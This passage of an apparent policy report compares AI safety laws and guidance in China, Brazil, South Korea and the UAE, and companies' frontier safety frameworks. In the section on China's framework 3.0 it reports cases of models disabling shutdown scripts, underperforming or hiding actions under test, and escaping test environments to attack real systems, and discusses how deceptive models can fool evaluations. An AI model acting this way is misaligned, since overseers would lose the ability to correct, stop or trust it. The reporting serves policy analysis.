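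Critics of the content rules focus on their purpose. CSET (2025) interprets the standards as a response to the leadership's fear that AI will produce material the Communist Party finds objectionable. Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) warns that political requirements increasingly shape how AI systems are designed and run. On this view, the system works as intended, and strengthening it would give the state more control over speech without making anyone safer from a pandemic. According to CSET, the standards body has also become less transparent, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the quality of the tests.

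Content control may also divert effort from severe risks. Staff have to update 10,000 keywords every week and thousands of questions every month, and these are often the same people who would otherwise test for dangerous abilities. A company that has passed an official safety assessment may also feel that it has done enough. It is hard to prove that either effect is large. Without the filing rules, Chinese developers might have spent the money that now goes to compliance on making their models more capable, especially since Elmgren and colleagues found that Chinese policy puts development and growth ahead of frontier safety.

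The argument about machinery is convincing for the legal powers but much less so for the tests. Models should have to refuse questions about nerve agents, and the present system could require this with little extra work, provided such questions had their own pass mark, close to 100%. Testing whether a model can run a cyberattack or deceive its developer takes specialists, time and access to the model before anyone publishes its weights. The CAC couldn't do that for two services a day. It would have to select the few strongest models, and the Interim Measures give it no threshold for doing so.

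## Brazil's AI bill and its duties on systemic risk

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 would make developers of the riskiest general-purpose AI test their models and document the results before commercial release. Like South Korea's Act, it would let them release a model without official approval. The bill is not yet law. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, was still considering it in early November 2026.

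In Brazil's Congress, a rapporteur writes the version of a bill that a committee votes on. The Senate's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, set out the AI bill's full text in *Complementação de voto* on 3 December 2024. The Senate passed the bill a week later with few changes, according to the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), though some article numbers may have shifted.

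### What developers would have to do

Five articles deal with general-purpose and generative AI:

| Article | Who it covers | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | Developers of general-purpose and generative AI | They must assess the system's expected level of risk, including any systemic risk |
| 30 | The same developers, if there is systemic risk | They must meet seven requirements before commercial release |
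| 31 | Developers of any generative AI | Before commercial release, they must identify, analyse and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, free expression and reliable information |
| 32 | Developers whose models other companies build on | They must cooperate with those companies to reduce risks |
| 33 | The regulator | It may simplify or waive these duties, and it approves codes of conduct |

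Systemic risk therefore adds the seven requirements of Article 30. The developer must:

- describe the model;
- document the tests and analyses it used to find and manage reasonably foreseeable risks, as far as this is appropriate and technically feasible;
- document the risks that it can't reduce;
- use only data that it collected and handled lawfully;
- publish a summary of the training data;
- follow standards for saving energy and reducing waste;
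- write technical documentation and clear instructions for companies that build on the model.

Only the requirements on tests and remaining risks directly concern frontier risk. If a developer found that its model gave useful advice on making a nerve agent, Article 30 would require the developer to record this, and Article 31 would require it to take some measures to reduce the risk. Neither article specifies how far the risk must fall before the developer may release the model.

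Brazil's bill wouldn't require the developer to send its test results to anyone. Under Article 31, officials can ask for evidence of its safety measures, but only as part of a formal administrative case, so they would need some reason to open a case before seeing any evidence. South Korea's Article 32 is better on this point because it requires developers to submit their results to the minister.

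The bill covers open-weight models more clearly than the Korean or Chinese rules do. Article 30 applies even if the developer distributes its model under a free or open-source licence. A company like DeepSeek, which gives models away and also sells access to them, would find it hard to claim an exemption. A research institute that sells nothing might have a better case, since the duties apply before release "for commercial purposes".

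Article 42 would also require companies to report serious incidents, including risks to life, interruptions to critical infrastructure and grave violations of fundamental rights. Because a risk to life is enough, the duty would cover some near misses that South Korea's draft notice seems to leave out. But companies would not have to report anything until regulators had set the deadline and decided how to judge severity.

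### Who decides that a risk is systemic

Article 29 requires the developer to make the first assessment of its own system. The bill defines systemic risk as a significant impact on fundamental rights, without a numerical threshold or list of capabilities to check against. This wording had not changed by July 2025, when Batista (2025) quoted it at a hearing in the Chamber in *Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023*. Developers have an incentive to find no systemic risk in their models, because that finding frees them from all seven requirements of Article 30.

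Article 12 would provide a partial check by letting the national regulator, after hearing the developer, reclassify a system and order a study of its impact. But the article relies on the criteria in the bill's chapter on banned and high-risk uses, which doesn't mention systemic risk. A developer could therefore argue that officials have no power to overrule it on systemic risk.

Article 29 has a drafting error that makes this worse. It refers developers to the high-risk criteria in "Section I" of its own chapter, but that section contains only general provisions. The criteria the drafters presumably meant include harm to cybersecurity and difficulty in supervising a system, but not help with weapons. A regulation could fix much of this by listing dangerous abilities that count as systemic risk.

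For most other AI, the first assessment would be optional. Article 12 says a company "may" assess a system's level of risk before putting it on the market, and calls this good practice. A company that did could get faster treatment in later checks and a lighter penalty if something went wrong. Gomes explains that earlier versions made the assessment compulsory and that he relaxed the rule out of respect for economic freedom.

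There is a good argument for making the assessment compulsory again. A company that never assesses its hiring software may never notice that the software is high-risk and subject to stricter duties, and regulators can demand an assessment only if they know the system exists. A full assessment of every spam filter would waste a lot of time, but a one-page compulsory check would probably catch most of the serious cases with little effort.

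The choice should matter less for frontier models, because under Article 29 developers of general-purpose and generative AI "must" make the assessment. A reluctant developer might quote Gomes, who describes the assessment as good practice without mentioning an exception for these developers. But courts usually apply a specific rule over a general one.

### Bans and high-risk uses

Most of the bill's stricter rules depend on what people use AI for. Article 13 bans systems that pose "excessive risk", including those meant to manipulate people into harmful behaviour, predict who will commit a crime, or help produce child sexual abuse material. It also bans unfair social scoring by the state, autonomous weapons, and live facial recognition in public places, with several exceptions for the police. The bill doesn't apply to systems built and used only for national defence, which weakens the ban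 on autonomous weapons.

Article 14 lists 12 kinds of high-risk use, including hiring, university admissions, medical diagnosis, border control, self-driving vehicles and safety equipment in water and electricity networks. Developers and users of such systems would have to test them, keep records, guard against discrimination and assess the effects on fundamental rights before release. People affected by a high-risk system could ask for an explanation and have a human review its decisions.

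These priorities reflect harms that Brazilians already suffer. *Regular a inteligência artificial sem sufocar o futuro* (Diniz and Redondo, 2026) cites 16 cases of sexual deepfakes made in Brazilian schools, with at least 72 victims, all under 18. Such deepfakes can be made with a small model on a home computer, so a law based on training compute would not cover them.

A law based on uses can miss the risks of a general-purpose model, which has no single use and whose most dangerous abilities may have nothing to do with the purposes its developer advertises. The bill's Article 13 bans several systems only if they have a harmful "purpose", which a general chatbot doesn't. The bill does require developers to take measures against banned uses of their systems, so a chatbot's maker would have to make it harder to generate child abuse images, but the list of banned uses doesn't include designing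 a pathogen.

Article 15 would let regulators add new high-risk uses, and one of the grounds is potential systemic harm to cybersecurity. They could therefore bring automated hacking tools under the stricter rules without a new law. They would first have to consult the public and study the costs. That makes sense for hiring software but may be too slow if a new model suddenly makes attacks much easier.

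### ANPD and the sector regulators

The bill would create a national system for regulating AI, known by its Portuguese initials SIA. The data protection authority, ANPD, would coordinate it. Existing regulators, such as Anvisa for health products, Anatel for telecommunications and Susep for insurance, would supervise AI in their own sectors. A council for cooperation between regulators and a committee of scientists would advise them.

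ANPD would also regulate any economic activity that has no regulator of its own. No Brazilian agency supervises general-purpose chatbots as a sector, so ANPD would probably deal with OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek itself. Its expertise is in personal data, so it would need new staff or outside help to judge tests of a model's hacking ability. The bill lets it order audits of high-risk systems and accredit outside organisations to check compliance, which could give a future Brazilian safety institute a formal role.

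The boundary between ANPD and the sector regulators isn't entirely clear. Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research organisation, asks how ANPD's power to fill gaps fits with its power to set general rules that the other regulators must follow. If a hospital's chatbot gave a patient dangerous advice, the health regulator would normally take the case. But if the fault lay in an underlying model that banks and schools also use, ANPD would be the more natural choice. The bill requires the regulators to cooperate but doesn't settle which of them would handle such a case.

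The Senate's plan also has a constitutional problem. In Brazil, only the president can propose a law that creates federal executive bodies or gives them new duties, and the Senate's bill came from a senator, Rodrigo Pacheco. A court could therefore strike down the part on supervision, even if the president signed the bill. The government introduced Bill 6237/2025 to avoid this problem, according to CGI.br, the committee of government, business, academic and civil society members that steers Brazil's internet policy.

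The government's bill reached the Chamber on 8 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance*. It would create a similar system, but headed by a new Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence. The text reproduced by IAB (2026), an association of Brazilian lawyers, gives the council's seats to the heads of up to five ministries and of ANPD. The system would also include a committee of experts and a committee of civil society representatives.

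The Senate's text puts an authority with "technical and decision-making autonomy" in charge, while the government's version puts ministers above that authority. Ministers could get the intelligence services and the police to act quickly if a model became a security threat, but they could also be lenient with a foreign company that had promised to build data centres in Brazil. Leaving decisions about individual companies to ANPD would reduce that risk, even if ministers set overall policy.

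### Fines and suspensions

Article 50 allows fines of up to R$50 million per infraction, a little over $9 million at 2025 exchange rates. For companies, it also refers to a limit of 2% of the group's gross revenue in Brazil in the previous year, excluding taxes. The wording is garbled, and it is unclear which limit applies when the two differ. For a group with R$10 billion in Brazilian revenue, 2% would be R$200 million, four times the fixed amount. Brazil's data protection law uses the same two figures but clearly makes R$50 million the ceiling.

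Even R$50 million is more than 400 times South Korea's maximum fine, but it would still be small for the largest American developers. A fine based on Brazilian revenue also wouldn't increase with their sales in other countries.

A stronger power would let regulators suspend the development, supply or operation of a system, temporarily or permanently. They could also take preventive measures before a case ended if they had good reason to fear irreparable harm. This may be the bill's most useful provision for frontier risk, because officials could act on a credible warning before anyone was hurt.

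Suspension would put pressure on a foreign developer mainly by threatening its access to a large market. Diniz and Redondo report that 50 million Brazilians use generative AI and that, according to OpenAI, only the United States and India use ChatGPT more. OpenAI would probably rather hand over a test report than lose its Brazilian users.

Most of the law would take effect 730 days after publication, so even if the president signed it in January 2027, companies would have until about January 2029 to comply with those provisions. Two years is reasonable for a hospital that has to review its software, but frontier AI developers could release several generations of models in that time.

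### The bill's passage through Congress

Pacheco, then the Senate's president, introduced the bill in 2023. A temporary committee on AI held at least 13 public hearings, and Gomes wrote several versions during 2024. An attempt to vote on his report failed. Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news site, blamed lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry, as well as resistance from the right.

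Gomes then made concessions, and the committee approved his text on 5 December. The full Senate passed it five days later, with only four senators recorded as opposed. The bill reached the Chamber on 17 March 2025, where it went to a special committee chaired by Luísa Canziani, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur.

Ribeiro first planned to deliver his report by the end of 2025 but missed that date. On 28 May 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said he expected the report on 9 June and a vote before the end of the year, according to TNOnline's *Câmara vai votar a IA, diz Motta*. He acknowledged that some people wanted to leave the bill until 2027, but he thought Congress couldn't wait. The committee postponed the report again.

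The delay came partly from disagreement over the bill's substance. Ribeiro told reporters that he would remove the risk classification from the bill and let regulators decide what counts as high-risk, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Relator do projeto de IA propõe deixar classificação de risco de sistemas*. He argued that a technology can be risky when it is new and become safe after testing. That is true, but the Senate's text already lets regulators revise the high-risk list. Without the list, companies would not know their duties until each regulator had written its own rules.

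It is unclear how Ribeiro's plan would affect the duties on systemic risk. He could keep Articles 29 to 33, since they cover a type of model, but the assessment in Article 29 uses criteria from the classification he wants to remove.

The plan would also slow the bill down, because removing the risk classification is a substantive change, and any such change by the Chamber must go back to the Senate. Diário do Nordeste's *Projetos sobre IA ganham força no Congresso* reports that Ribeiro hoped for a compromise that would avoid this step.

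A rival bill, 762/2026, appeared in February 2026. It would focus on sectors where an error can kill people, violate their rights or disrupt essential services, instead of setting rules for all AI. The Chamber is considering both bills together. The narrower bill would spare many companies from regulation and might protect power grids and hospitals from badly designed systems. It would probably do less to address frontier risk, because the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't belong to any of these sectors, even if someone uses its model to attack one.

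Brazil's general election in October 2026 then took up much of the politicians' attention. In late August, PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) reported that Ribeiro was still following the bill during the campaign, while Diniz and Redondo described it as stuck. By 5 November, Ribeiro had not presented an opinion, the formal report the committee must vote on.

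The current Chamber's ordinary session ends on 22 December, and the newly elected Chamber takes office in February 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, a bill from the Senate carries over, but a special committee does not. Unless deputies vote on the bill in the last weeks of the year, the new Chamber will have to set up another committee or find another route for the bill, and it could choose a new rapporteur with different views on risk. A quick vote in early 2027 therefore seems unlikely, though the work from years of hearings and negotiation wouldn't be lost.

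### Objections from industry and civil society

Many of the complaints about cost and bureaucracy reached the Senate as amendments. Gomes accepted some of them:

| Proposed change | Gomes's answer |
|---|---|
| Apply the duties on general-purpose and generative AI only to high-risk systems | Rejected, because the text makes clear that the duties concern systems with systemic risk |
| Remove ANPD's power over sectors without a regulator | Kept the power but reworded it to show that it only fills gaps |
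| Give business confederations seats in the supervisory system | Rejected, because the system coordinates public bodies |
| Take internet platforms' AI off the high-risk list | Accepted, because the description was too vague and could have affected free expression |

His answer on general-purpose AI is only partly right, because Article 30 applies only to systems with systemic risk but Articles 29, 31 and 32 have no such limit. A start-up that builds a small image generator would have to assess and reduce the generator's risks under Articles 29 and 31. Regulators could lighten this burden, since the bill requires them to set different criteria for small companies and allows ANPD to waive duties when the risk is low.

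Other critics worry about who can afford to comply. Alisson Possa, who teaches digital law at Ibmec Brasília, told Diário do Nordeste that global technology companies mustn't be able to use the rules as a barrier against Brazilian rivals. General paperwork could create such a barrier, because a large company can spread the cost over millions of customers. Strict systemic-risk duties on the most capable models are much less likely to, because they would fall almost entirely on foreign developers.

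Some experts would replace most of the bill's detail with general principles. Slides from a hearing, published by the Câmara dos Deputados, recommend such a law, with sector regulators taking the lead once they have the necessary training. This would be easier to keep up to date. But broad principles give a regulator little to use against a developer that says it has already been careful, and training staff at a dozen agencies to evaluate frontier models would be slower and more expensive than training one team at ANPD.

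Civil society groups mostly think the bill is too lenient. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital rights organisations, wants a total ban on live facial recognition for public security. The Senate's text partly addresses this concern by requiring any such use to be proportionate, strictly necessary and subject to control by the courts. André Fernandes, who directs a research institute in Recife and belongs to the coalition, told Brasil de Fato that the technology was especially dangerous in policing.

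The coalition also wants to delete the word "purpose" from the ban on manipulative and exploitative systems, because intent is hard to prove and the harm is the same without it. Under the current wording, if an advanced chatbot learned to manipulate lonely users because that kept them talking, its developer could truthfully deny intending this. But without the word "purpose", the ban could make a developer liable for a single harmful conversation among billions. A ban on systems that foreseeably cause serious harm would be a compromise.

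Copyright has drawn more attention in the Chamber than any severe risk. The Senate's text would make developers pay for the protected works they use in training. Reimont, a deputy from the governing Workers' Party, wrote to Ribeiro about reports that some members wanted to remove the copyright chapter, according to Brasil 247's *Reimont defende direitos autorais na regulamentação da IA*. He and several groups of artists and journalists say removing it would let technology companies use people's work without permission or payment. Objections to the bill barely mention biological weapons or loss of control, so the duties on systemic risk face little opposition, though few people would defend them if the Chamber started cutting the text.

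### The law that applies now

Until Congress passes an AI law, AI companies in Brazil have to follow existing laws. The data protection law of 2018 covers personal data used to train or run AI systems, and lets people request a review of fully automated decisions. Under the consumer code of 1990, a supplier is liable for harm from a defective product or service even if it wasn't at fault. The Civil Code covers most other claims for damages. Separate laws cover copyright, competition and the protection of children online, and the electoral court has banned deepfakes in campaigns since 2024.

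ANPD has used its existing powers against a major AI developer. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI, with a fine of R$50,000 for each day of non-compliance. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to explain its use of data more clearly to users and make it easier for them to object. The case shows that a Brazilian regulator can change a foreign developer's behaviour in a few weeks.

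But ANPD could act because the dispute was about personal data. If a company handled all its data lawfully but released a model that could plan a cyberattack, ANPD would have no obvious reason to intervene. Victims could sue for damages after an attack, but would have to show that the model contributed to it. None of these laws requires developers to check a model for such abilities before releasing it.

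## Government guidelines and technical standards on severe risk

China has updated its guidance on severe AI risks every year since 2024, and officials are now turning part of it into a binding standard for AI agents. South Korea's internet security agency has also issued guidance for agents. The UAE has a short statement of principles, and Brazil's AI bill leaves much of the detail to rules and codes that regulators would write.

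### How a guideline gains force

A guideline can gain force when a committee turns its general advice into a technical standard with requirements that officials can check. Chinese officials do this kind of checking with the country's standard for filing, even though it is formally optional.

When a large buyer such as a health ministry requires its suppliers to follow a guideline, they may do so for all their customers, because maintaining two versions of a product is expensive.

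Officials can also use guidelines to interpret vague laws, but Brazil's consumer code directly forbids suppliers from selling products or services that break official standards or, where none exist, those of ABNT, the national standards association. A Brazilian standard on testing AI could therefore affect developers that sell to consumers even if Congress never passes the AI bill.

A government can also make a guideline compulsory once companies have had time to find its flaws, as China is doing with AI agents.

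### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

The main Chinese guideline on severe risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has published a new version each September since 2024, with guidance from the CAC, the internet regulator. The Geopolitechs commentary *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* presents the annual updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without issuing new binding rules.

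The framework has no legal force of its own. A foreign ministry spokesperson said version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026, makes recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also covers cyber weapons that find and exploit software flaws across many targets.

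Version 1.0 includes two technical measures on weapons of mass destruction. Developers should keep sensitive data about such weapons out of their training material and improve their ability to trace how people use their systems.

TC260 already knew of the danger of weapons misuse before version 2.0, though that version may well treat it in more detail. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, presents it as one of the areas where version 2.0 went significantly further.

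In 2024 TC260 treated loss of control as a future possibility. It listed the risk under ethical risks, next to discrimination, and described an AI that might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize power from humans. Its technical measures for ethical risks were to filter training data for discrimination and to give AI in sensitive sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure, effective emergency controls. Neither measure would help a developer find out whether a model was likely to resist control.

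Version 2.0 added more practical precautions. According to Geopolitechs, these include switches for shutting a system down and ways for developers to roll back an update that goes wrong.

By 2026 loss of control was no longer only a worry about the future. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists deceiving testers, hiding abilities and refusing instructions among the safety risks of models themselves. It cites three kinds of reported incident:

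- a model that received an order to shut down changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with its task;
- a model that noticed it was in a test deliberately did worse, or concealed what it had done, to get a more favourable result;
- a model that wanted a better test score exploited weaknesses in its test environment, escaped and broke into real systems outside.

TC260 names no companies, but the last incident closely resembles one in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models.

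The introduction to version 3.0 also raises the possibility that AI will improve itself faster than people can predict or control. TC260 calls for vigilance about this and for internationally agreed principles on catastrophic risks. That is a marked change from CAICT's November 2025 report, which gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority.

If models can recognise tests and hide their abilities, a developer's own assessment is weak evidence that its model is safe. An official who helped explain version 3.0 said that it combines companies' self-assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Outside checks make it harder for a company to conceal a bad result, but a third party that runs a similar test on a deceptive model may get the same misleading answer, unless it can also inspect the model's internal workings or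 disguise the test better.

The outside checks are also incomplete. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technical support centre told the same broadcaster that China urgently needed more regular professional testing, citing contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of models' safeguards.

The list of risks in version 1.0 has no entry for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The closest risk it lists is that a flaw in a base model can spread to products built on it. According to the Carnegie Endowment, version 2.0 responded to the worldwide spread of open-source models over the following year.

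In version 3.0, TC260 identifies the central problem with open models: users may remove, weaken or get around the safeguards, and the developer can't update or repair every copy. TC260 also criticizes closed models because their safety rules are hard for outsiders to audit and for users to adjust.

This balance suits China, since most of its leading developers release their weights while the leading American ones don't, but it is also partly justified. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to investigate the July intrusion because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work.

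For frontier risk, testing before release matters much more for open-weight models than for closed ones. A developer can let auditors examine a closed model at any time, but it can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it.

### How the framework grades risk

Version 1.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework recommended grading AI systems by risk but didn't explain how. Version 2.0 grades them by where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. The five risk levels are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

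A program that suggests captions for a small museum would do well on all three criteria. An advanced agent that controlled part of a national power grid would do badly on all of them, and its developer would need much stronger precautions.

Version 3.0 keeps all three criteria, but the method is less suitable for a general-purpose open-weight model. Such a model has no fixed use, and its developer may not know how many people run it. Even if only 200 people had downloaded a very capable model, one of them could use it to prepare an attack. Only the level of intelligence is likely to reveal this danger, so it would have to outweigh the other two criteria.

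Version 1.0 of TC260's framework, released in 2024, recommends that systems above a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity be registered, and that their developers protect them at every stage from design to maintenance. It gives no figure, and more than two years later, China's binding rules still have no such threshold.

The framework also covers matters that have little to do with severe harm from AI models. Versions 1.0 and 3.0 list foreign export controls on chips and software as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies. Version 3.0 also covers ideological security and the loss of cultural diversity, according to OhmyNews's *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), a column on a South Korean news site. A developer with a small safety team can't tell from a list this long what to do first, which makes the grading system more important.

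### From recommendations to binding standards

The OhmyNews column describes how the framework is supposed to reach companies. TC260 brings together 26 organisations to write it, standards bodies turn it into national standards, each industry writes its own rules, and companies apply them. Several documents are now at different stages of this process:

| Document | Stage | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Guide to securing AI applications | TC260 consulted on a draft in January 2026 | Voluntary |
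| Seven documents on how AI agents identify themselves and cooperate | Officials released them in July 2026 | Voluntary |
| Standard for classifying and grading AI applications | TC260 was inviting experts to help draft it after version 2.0 | Depends on the final version |
| Basic safety requirements for AI agent applications | The national standards authority ordered work on it in July 2026 | Mandatory once in force |

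The January guide is voluntary, but it might spread through procurement. TC260's draft *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026) lists Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Xiaomi among its drafters, along with two of China's largest state banks and data centres belonging to the health, education and emergency authorities. These organisations buy a lot of technology, and if they wrote the guide into their contracts, suppliers would have to follow it whatever its legal status.

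China's mandatory standard for AI agents is the clearest case of guidance becoming binding. The industry weekly 网信产业动态周报 calls it the world's first compulsory national standard on the safety of AI agents. Under China's Standardization Law, companies may not sell products or provide services that fail a mandatory standard. Officials had only just begun drafting the agent standard in the summer of 2026, so companies don't yet have to comply with it.

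Two earlier documents suggest what the standard might contain. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents. Under the policy, developers should be able to notice improper behaviour, intervene, block it and recover from the damage. Users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and should have the final say.

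According to the OhmyNews column, an appendix to version 3.0 says that each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and that a person should approve high-risk actions. An agent that books business trips, for instance, could read calendars but not payroll records, and would have to ask before spending a large sum. When a company retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and stop any processes still running. The columnist compares this to managing staff from hiring to departure.

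These controls would limit the damage from many accidents, though someone building an agent to attack others could leave them out. They also don't measure what the underlying model can do if it gets past them.

China's focus on agents is understandable after the events of 2026. The Standard reported that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. Later that month Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. A standard for agents offered in China would give limited protection against that threat, because a foreign attacker wouldn't follow it. But an agent with few permissions would do less damage if an attacker took it over.

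Guidance on weapons has progressed much less than guidance on agents. The advice to keep weapons data out of training dates from September 2024, but the filing standard that took effect over a year later doesn't include it. Adding it would have been an obvious way to make the advice enforceable.

### AI and chemical weapons in the arms-control white paper

On 27 November 2025 the State Council Information Office, which publishes the Chinese government's policy papers, released a white paper on arms control. It describes the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent". These chemicals have industrial uses but can also be used in weapons. The white paper mentions a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently co-hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the global ban on such weapons.

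According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the white paper appears to be the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight the link between AI and dual-use chemicals. Its sections on biological and nuclear weapons don't mention AI. The newsletter suggests that officials may have wanted to draw attention to their workshop, since Chinese government bodies have raised AI's biological and nuclear dangers elsewhere.

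That explanation is plausible, because TC260 had named all three kinds of weapon a year earlier. But the omission still matters, because a policy paper from the central government carries more political weight than a technical framework. The white paper also deals mainly with relations between states. It calls for human control of weapon systems and for reducing the risk of AI-related proliferation, but contains no instructions for developers on testing chatbots.

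Other Chinese documents from the same month were just as uneven. CAICT's 58-page report on AI safety didn't discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks, though CAICT's president had previously stressed their importance. The World Internet Conference's expert committee proposed that countries jointly restrict the use of AI in sensitive areas of weapons research.

In an academic essay, Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, warned that people can fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards and then use it to obtain or reconstruct dangerous biological material. She also pointed out that the Biological Weapons Convention has no legally binding verification system, so no existing inspectorate could take on AI as well.

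### South Korea's guidance for AI agents

South Korea has treated AI agents mainly as a security problem. In September 2026 the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) announced guidance that covers limits on the tools an agent can use, tamper-resistant logs, human approval for high-risk actions, and shutdown controls.

These measures work best together. Limits on tools reduce the harm an agent can do before anyone notices, and an approval step gives a person the chance to refuse. If something still goes wrong, staff can shut the agent down and use the logs to find out what happened. TC260's example of a model that disabled its own shutdown script shows why the agent must not be able to reach the shutdown control, and the logs need the same protection.

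For the most capable models, the South Korean science ministry's guidelines on advanced AI safety have a stronger legal basis than China's framework, because they accompany the duties in Article 32 of the AI Basic Act. If a model came under Article 32, a developer that ignored the guidelines would have to persuade the ministry that it had met those duties another way.

The OhmyNews columnist argues that South Korea regulates AI according to where people use it, the United States according to how powerful it is, and China according to what it does. The description of South Korea fits its rules on high-impact AI, but Article 32 depends partly on training compute, which is a measure of power.

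The columnist also says that South Korea has no national system for the identity, permissions and retirement of agents, although its AI Safety Institute has been preparing principles on agents with Singapore. KISA's guidance covers at least some questions about permissions, so the criticism seems too strong on that point. But China appears to have a clearer plan for making such guidance compulsory.

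### Principles in the UAE and unfinished guidance in Brazil

The UAE government's position on AI policy, which builds on an earlier national charter for the development and use of AI, has six principles: advancement, collaboration, community, ethics, sustainability and safety. The safety principle mentions the country's Cybersecurity Council and its work on international standards. The document does not recommend or require that developers test models for dangerous capabilities.

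Two of the UAE's foreign policy positions come closer to addressing severe risk. The country supports "checkpoints" within AI tools that would let governments confirm that the tools meet ethical standards. It also supports international rules to hold countries responsible for developing AI intended to harm or destabilise others.

The document doesn't explain what a checkpoint is, who would run it or what would happen if a model failed. The idea could still become useful, because a checkpoint that let officials examine a model before release would give the UAE more power over developers than South Korea has under Article 32. The proposed international rules would apply to states that intend harm, so they wouldn't cover a company that carelessly released a dangerous model.

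The UAE also belongs to the Friends Group of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The process's voluntary code of conduct directs developers of advanced AI to pay attention to chemical, biological and nuclear risks. An Emirati developer could start there for practical advice, but the UAE's membership doesn't oblige any company to follow the code.

In Brazil, practical guidance on severe risk could come from the codes of conduct that the regulator would approve under the Senate's bill. Such a code could classify help with biological weapons as a systemic risk and describe an acceptable test for it. Developers might welcome this because they would know in advance what the regulator expected. ANPD would probably approve the code, and it would need advice on weapons from biologists, chemists and the security services.

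### What a developer should do about biological and chemical weapons

Suppose a company has trained a model to help with laboratory work and worries that it could also help someone make a toxin. The advice it gets depends heavily on the country:

| Country | What the company should do | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| China | Keep sensitive weapons data out of training, remove features that people might abuse and trace how customers use the system | Recommendations in version 1.0 of the framework |
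| South Korea | Assess and reduce the model's risks in general, and submit the results to the minister | Law, but only for high-performance AI |
| UAE | Follow broad principles on safety and ethics | Policy statement |
| Brazil | Document tests for foreseeable risks and take measures to reduce them | Bill still in Congress |

China's advice is the most specific. Filtering the training data is particularly valuable for an open-weight model, because a user can remove a model's refusals much more easily than teach it a subject it never learned. But much of the knowledge behind biological weapons also appears in ordinary medical research. TC260 doesn't specify which data counts as sensitive, so one company might remove only a few weapons manuals, which would achieve little, while another might remove half of the virology literature and make its model much less useful for laboratory work.

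A company's ability to trace how customers use its model depends on how it releases the model. If people use it through the company's own website, staff can look for suspicious patterns, such as a user who asks how to grow a pathogen, then how to dry it, then how to spread it through the air. If people run the model on their own computers, the company can't see how they use it.

Neither precaution measures how dangerous the company's model is. To measure that, the company could ask people without specialist training to plan difficult laboratory tasks, giving some a version of the model that doesn't refuse and others only a search engine. It could then see how much better the first group does. The company also needs to decide before the test how large a difference would stop the release, because it will be tempted to explain away a bad result afterwards.

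The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary document from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, sets thresholds for biological and chemical risks, but China's separate advice on weapons data and tracing does not.

In South Korea, Article 32 almost certainly would not apply, because a specialised biology model would be trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP. KISA's guidance could help if the model worked as an agent, since a person would have to approve high-risk actions such as ordering a dangerous chemical. However, this would not stop someone who wants a weapon and is also the person approving the actions.

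## Companies' own frontier safety frameworks

None of the four governments has set a level of dangerous capability at which a developer must withhold a model. Companies can set their own levels in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. G42 in the UAE has a fairly complete framework. Naver in South Korea had one too, but in July 2026 it adopted a new version that barely covers frontier risk. In China, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have signed general safety promises, but none had published its own framework by June 2026.

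### What a framework contains

METR, the American organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 such policies. A complete one has six parts:

- a list of dangers, most often biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research;
- a capability threshold for each danger;
- tests that show how close a model is to the threshold, with rules on when to run them and how hard testers must try to bring out the ability;
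- stronger safeguards for models at the threshold, against both misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights;
- a rule for stopping release or development if the safeguards aren't good enough;
- review by people who didn't build the model.

The safeguards and the stopping rule both depend on the threshold, so a vague threshold weakens the whole policy. Magic, an American developer of coding models, has one of the more exact thresholds. Its model would reach the threshold for cyberattacks if, among other things, it cut an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws to a tenth or less.

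A numerical threshold can still be lenient. xAI tests whether its models lie under pressure, and its rule allows the release of a model that lies in just under half of the cases.

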